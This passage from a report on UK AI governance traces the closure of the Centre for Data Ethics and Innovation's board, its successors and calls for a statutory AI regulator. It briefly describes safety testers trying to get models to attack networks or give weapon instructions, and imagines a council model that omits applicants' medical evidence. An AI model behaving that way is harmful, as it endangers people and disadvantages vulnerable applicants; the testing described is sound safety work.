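The second complaint was that ministers had lost interest in the Centre. The former official pointed out that it had worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state, and said of the government, "They weren't invested in what we were doing". The board member was disappointed that the AI White Paper of March 2023 had not promoted the ATRS. Oswald agreed publicly that the ATRS "deserves to be more widely known and adopted".

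The Centre's documents give the official some support. In May 2021 the government's response to both reviews was still a draft, nine months after ministers' own deadline for replying on online targeting. The government replied on 1 July in its *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (2021), which praised the reviews and listed policies they had informed. In 2023 Camrose said that the Centre would continue to develop tools, guidance and standards within DSIT, but he did not address the charge of neglect. DSIT did make the ATRS compulsory for government departments a few months later.

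Critics also believed the government cared more about future dangers than about AI already in use. The anonymous member told Computer Weekly that a focus on "existential" risks let ministers avoid the detail of current problems, such as how public bodies combined AI with human decisions. Lawrence, speaking on the record, called the debate about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every area, "a misleading framing". He argued that even people who accepted the idea still had to work out what regulation was needed now.

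The minutes of 5 September show that, before any newspaper reported the closure, board members said "AI safety" was ambiguous and needed a clear definition before the November summit. The staff answered that, for the summit and the Frontier AI Taskforce, "safety" meant long-term risks from the most advanced systems. Members then told Whittingdale that this framing might divide people working on AI, and suggested that the government define the word. The minutes record only that he thanked them for their feedback. Clark, the member with the most direct experience of building advanced AI systems, was absent, so the discussion may have lacked the best case for the government's priorities.

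Members were also worried about staff time. The Centre was helping to prepare the summit, drafting the government's response to a Lords inquiry into large language models, and running a new £1 million annual AI prize. The board feared that work on the ATRS would lose momentum, and asked Whittingdale how the department would support the Centre's work given its competing priorities on AI. On this evidence, attention and staff were moving towards frontier AI by September 2023, though the Centre was still working on bias, transparency and assurance. The evidence does not establish that DSIT closed the board because of this shift.

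The reaction from business was more limited than the headlines suggested. The Next Web reported unease among technology founders across the UK but named only one executive, Natalie Cramp of the data company Profusion, who said that the government "simply doesn't have a coherent strategy towards data and AI". *Government sacking independent AI advisors* (Horton, 2023) quoted her more fully, including her concern that data ethics was broader than AI and that nobody had explained how the government would pursue it without the board. Cramp had no inside knowledge of the decision, and her company sells data services. The article also said that the board was meant to oversee public bodies' use of AI, but the board only ever had the power to advise.

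## What took over the board's work?

No single body took over from the board. The Centre's civil servants continued working without it for sixteen months, until DSIT divided their work between three teams. Meanwhile, the government put far more money into testing the most powerful AI models. A new panel of outside experts on the government's own use of AI first met in March 2026, nearly two and a half years after the board's last meeting.

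### From the Centre to three separate teams

On 6 February 2024 the Centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA), dropping "ethics" from its name. In *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024), the government said the new name better described the staff's work, which was developing tools and techniques to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. The DSIT minister Ian Murray told Parliament in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025) that the renaming left the remit unchanged, although the functions had evolved since 2018. This is fair, because ministers had already moved the Centre from advising on policy to carrying it out in 2021.

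The unit had about 33 full-time staff in March 2024, according to Murray's answer of 21 October 2025. DSIT broke it up the following January. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), its farewell blog post, lists where the work went:

- The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs and sets standards for digital public services, took the work on public bodies. This included algorithmic transparency and privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations use data while revealing less about individuals.
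- A new AI Opportunities Unit took AI assurance and the Manchester Prize, the annual £1 million AI competition.
- The Digital Inclusion team took the research on public attitudes.

DSIT reasoned that specialists would do more good working close to the people adopting AI. An ethics specialist who works beside a project team can raise a problem before anyone builds the system. But bias in hiring software has much in common with bias in a benefits system, and after January 2025 no single team had the job of studying both.

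Murray's two accounts of the break-up do not match. In *Innovation* (2025), a written answer of 20 October, the minister confirmed that the public sector work had joined GDS. The next day Murray told Parliament that there was "no direct equivalence" between the RTA's functions and those of GDS, and that the functions had gone to other policy teams in DSIT. The first answer is more believable because it agrees with what the unit had published in January. In the second, Murray may have meant only that nobody in GDS did the RTA's whole job. The questioner had wanted staff numbers from before and after the split, but Murray gave only the figure for March 2024, so the answer does not show whether fewer people now do the work.

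It is also unclear how much DSIT used the pool of experts it had promised in 2023. The farewell post does not cover the pool, but it says more information will follow soon on a Responsible AI Advisory Panel that GDS would set up. Outside organisations are also involved in the assurance work. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, the professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

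### The Frontier AI Taskforce and the testing of powerful models

Ministers announced what became the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million. The Centre's first budget had been £9 million over three years. The Taskforce was first meant to help Britain build and use foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and to make them safe. By September it was concentrating on the risks from the most capable models.

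On 7 September 2023, two days before DSIT closed the Centre's board, the government named an external advisory board for the Taskforce. Its members included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a researcher on how to keep advanced AI under human control. The board was external to the Taskforce but not entirely to government, since the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser also sat on it. The timing shows that ministers had no general objection to advisory boards, but not that they meant this one to replace the Centre's, because the two had different jobs.

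In November, at the Bletchley summit, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body that tests advanced models and researches their dangers. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. They wanted it to study serious threats, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or make chemical or biological weapons, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This change put most of what the board had worked on outside the Institute's remit. Members of the old board had complained in 2023 that "safety" was ambiguous, and the new name removed much of the ambiguity.

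Testing a powerful model is a different task from scrutinising an algorithm in a public service. The Institute's testers examine what a model could do if someone misused it or if it were not properly controlled. They might try to get it to break into a computer network or give a novice usable instructions for a weapon. They can do much of this in a laboratory, and a dangerous ability matters wherever the model is available.

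Suppose instead that a council uses the same model to summarise housing applications for its staff. The model may refuse every request for help with a weapon and still leave out medical evidence more often when an applicant writes poor English. To find that out, someone has to compare the summaries with real applications, see whether staff check them, and follow what happens to applicants who appeal. A council with different forms and staff might get a different result. Many public bodies use much simpler tools. The 2020 grading model could not have helped anyone attack a network, but it gave many students lower grades than their teachers had proposed.

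Even in its own field, the Institute has no statutory power and developers deal with it voluntarily, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) pointed out. It resembles the Centre in that respect, despite its larger budget.

### The Responsible AI Advisory Panel

The closest successor to the board is the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel. The government announced it in January 2025, and in July DSIT (2025) invited people to express an interest in joining. The panel first met on 2 March 2026. Its chair, Jeni Tennison, used to lead the Open Data Institute and now runs Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have a say in how organisations use data.

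The GDS page on the panel lists fourteen other members. Neil Lawrence, the old board's last chair, is the only person to have served on both bodies. The Trades Union Congress and the Local Government Association each have a seat, and other members come from Lloyds Banking Group, the parenting website Mumsnet and Girlguiding. The panel also includes Laura Gilbert, who formerly led the government's Incubator for AI. The panel's terms of reference (GDS, 2025) set very different conditions from the old board's.

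| | Advisory Board, 2021–23 | Responsible AI Advisory Panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By ministers, through the public appointments process | By invitation, after an open call for expressions of interest |
| Pay | £10,800 a year | None |
| Time | Up to three days a month | One to two hours a month |
| Term | Two years, with a possible third | One year, with a possible extension |
| Published records | Agendas, minutes and a register of interests | A short summary of each full meeting |
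| Scope | The Centre's work on data and AI, in business and government | The government's own development and use of AI |
| Power | Advice only | Advice only, with the option to review government projects |

The most important difference is probably how much time members give. Three working days come to about 22 hours, close to the most a panel member is expected to give in a whole year. The old board could also question a unit of about thirty specialists on their work. The panel has a secretariat, which arranges meetings and supplies documents, and it works with the teams responsible for data ethics and for the ATRS. Unpaid membership may also deter people whose employers won't give them the time, although it means members have no income to lose from a department they are supposed to challenge.

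The panel's scope is narrower too. It would not cover the Centre's review of online targeting or the parts of the bias review on private recruitment and banking. The terms also exclude digital technologies "beyond AI", so someone could argue that the exam algorithm, as a statistical formula, would have been out of scope.

The panel can review individual government AI projects in detail if they are classified no higher than "official-sensitive", and the minister can ask for projects to come before it. Nothing in the old board's terms was this specific, so the panel has an advantage on paper. But departments are not routinely required to submit their projects, and the panel, like the Centre before it, has no power of its own to make them.

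Panel members draw up their own work programme, subject to discussion with the minister and a senior official. Ministers may ignore the panel's advice. The terms call the panel an "informal stakeholder group" and provide for a review after its first year, when officials will recommend to the minister whether it should continue. Like the board, the panel has no statutory basis.

Tennison (2026) wrote in a blog post that June, *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, that the panel "is not a governance body" and could not give assurance that public bodies were using AI responsibly. Its members also could not represent everyone affected by AI in public services. Tennison described the panel as a pilot that was still working out what kind of advice would be useful. It had settled on advising individual projects, helping ministers with wider problems such as how to buy AI systems,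 and helping the GDS AI team spread good practice.

### What the panel has advised on

The panel's main early project was Gov Voice, which is exploring whether AI that can hold a spoken conversation could help government call centres. Two subgroups worked with the project team before the second meeting in June 2026. According to GDS's summary (2026), members stressed that the government should measure public trust and what happens to callers, as well as efficiency. For instance, a call centre could shorten its queues by giving callers quick but wrong answers.

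One difficulty Tennison described is that a public body's language model may give wrong answers even when it looks up official documents first. To measure how often this happens, the body needs a set of real questions with good answers to compare against, and many public bodies have none. Tennison argued that a disclaimer might be enough for a private company but not for the state, because people may act on bad official advice and trust public services less afterwards. She also saw good uses, such as helping people outside office hours and those whose first language is not English.

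At the June meeting, members also learned about a programme on AI tutoring for school pupils. They discussed child safety, the role of parents, and the need for strong evidence before the government expanded the programme. They spent much of the meeting on the ATRS and on how to tell the public about AI in government. They also reviewed a working definition of responsible AI and looked for gaps in existing guidance. These subjects are close to the old board's concerns, and the panel is looking at some systems early enough to influence their design.

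However, the published record is thin. GDS published its summary of the first meeting two months later, covering introductions, ways of working and a first attempt to rank priorities (GDS, 2026). The June summary is more informative, but it does not set out the subgroups' advice on Gov Voice or the project team's response. The old board's minutes were also short, so the difference is one of degree. Tennison plans an independent final report at the end of the first term, which could show whether the panel changed any project.

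### The end of DSIT

In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished DSIT. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. GDS went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which had originally housed the Centre. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department.

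As a result, the panel belongs to GDS, which is now in the culture department, but advises on how the whole government uses AI, which is now the Cabinet Office's responsibility. Under its 2025 terms, the panel reported to a junior DSIT minister for AI and digital government. It is unclear which minister it reports to now, or whether it has met since June. The terms require a full meeting at least once a quarter, so a third meeting was due by September.

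Heloise Dunlop called the reorganisation a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank. Dunlop pointed out that the AI minister now worked across two departments, neither of which contained GDS, and argued that a move to the centre would not necessarily speed up the use of AI, since GDS had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) similarly argued that separating AI policy from digital and data policy would make good decisions harder.

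The change may help the government adopt AI faster, because the Cabinet Office is better placed than DSIT was to press other departments, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now attends Cabinet. It is less helpful to an advisory panel whose hosts no longer control the policy it advises on.

### The committee's call for a single AI body

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, concluded that too many bodies shared responsibility for AI and none coordinated them. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that many regulators dealt with some of the harms, under laws that were "patchy and confused", so people could be harmed by an AI system and have no redress. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

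The Centre was once responsible for finding such gaps, and the government later said other central teams were doing this work. The committee's findings suggest that ministers had not closed the gaps, though they don't prove that nobody was looking for them.

The committee wanted a single independent body, established by law. It would be the main point of contact for people worried about a use of AI, monitor harms, issue codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. Some high-risk systems would need approval before use. Rijo (2026) noted in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the regulator would also be able to take systems off the market. These powers go well beyond those of the Centre, which promised in 2018 not to regulate anything.

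According to Computer Weekly, regulators warned the committee in February that statutory powers alone could not deal with the ethical harms of AI, and a shortage of resources emerged from their evidence as the greatest obstacle. A new body could coordinate the existing regulators, but it would not by itself give them more staff.

Rijo recounted that the King's Speech of July 2024 included a plan to seek legal requirements for developers of the most powerful models, and that the committee was still waiting for a bill more than two years later. On 23 September 2026 the AI minister wrote to Liam Byrne, who in 2018 had criticised the Centre's lack of a statutory basis and now chaired the Commons business committee. The minister told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit it to a bill or a regulator (Narayan, 2026).

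The human rights committee was due a separate reply by 14 November. Three days after that deadline, ten campaigners and researchers wrote to Burnham that no reply had appeared. They asked for an independent oversight body with enough power and money to hold others to account. Open Rights Group, a digital rights group, published their letter on 1 December as *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).
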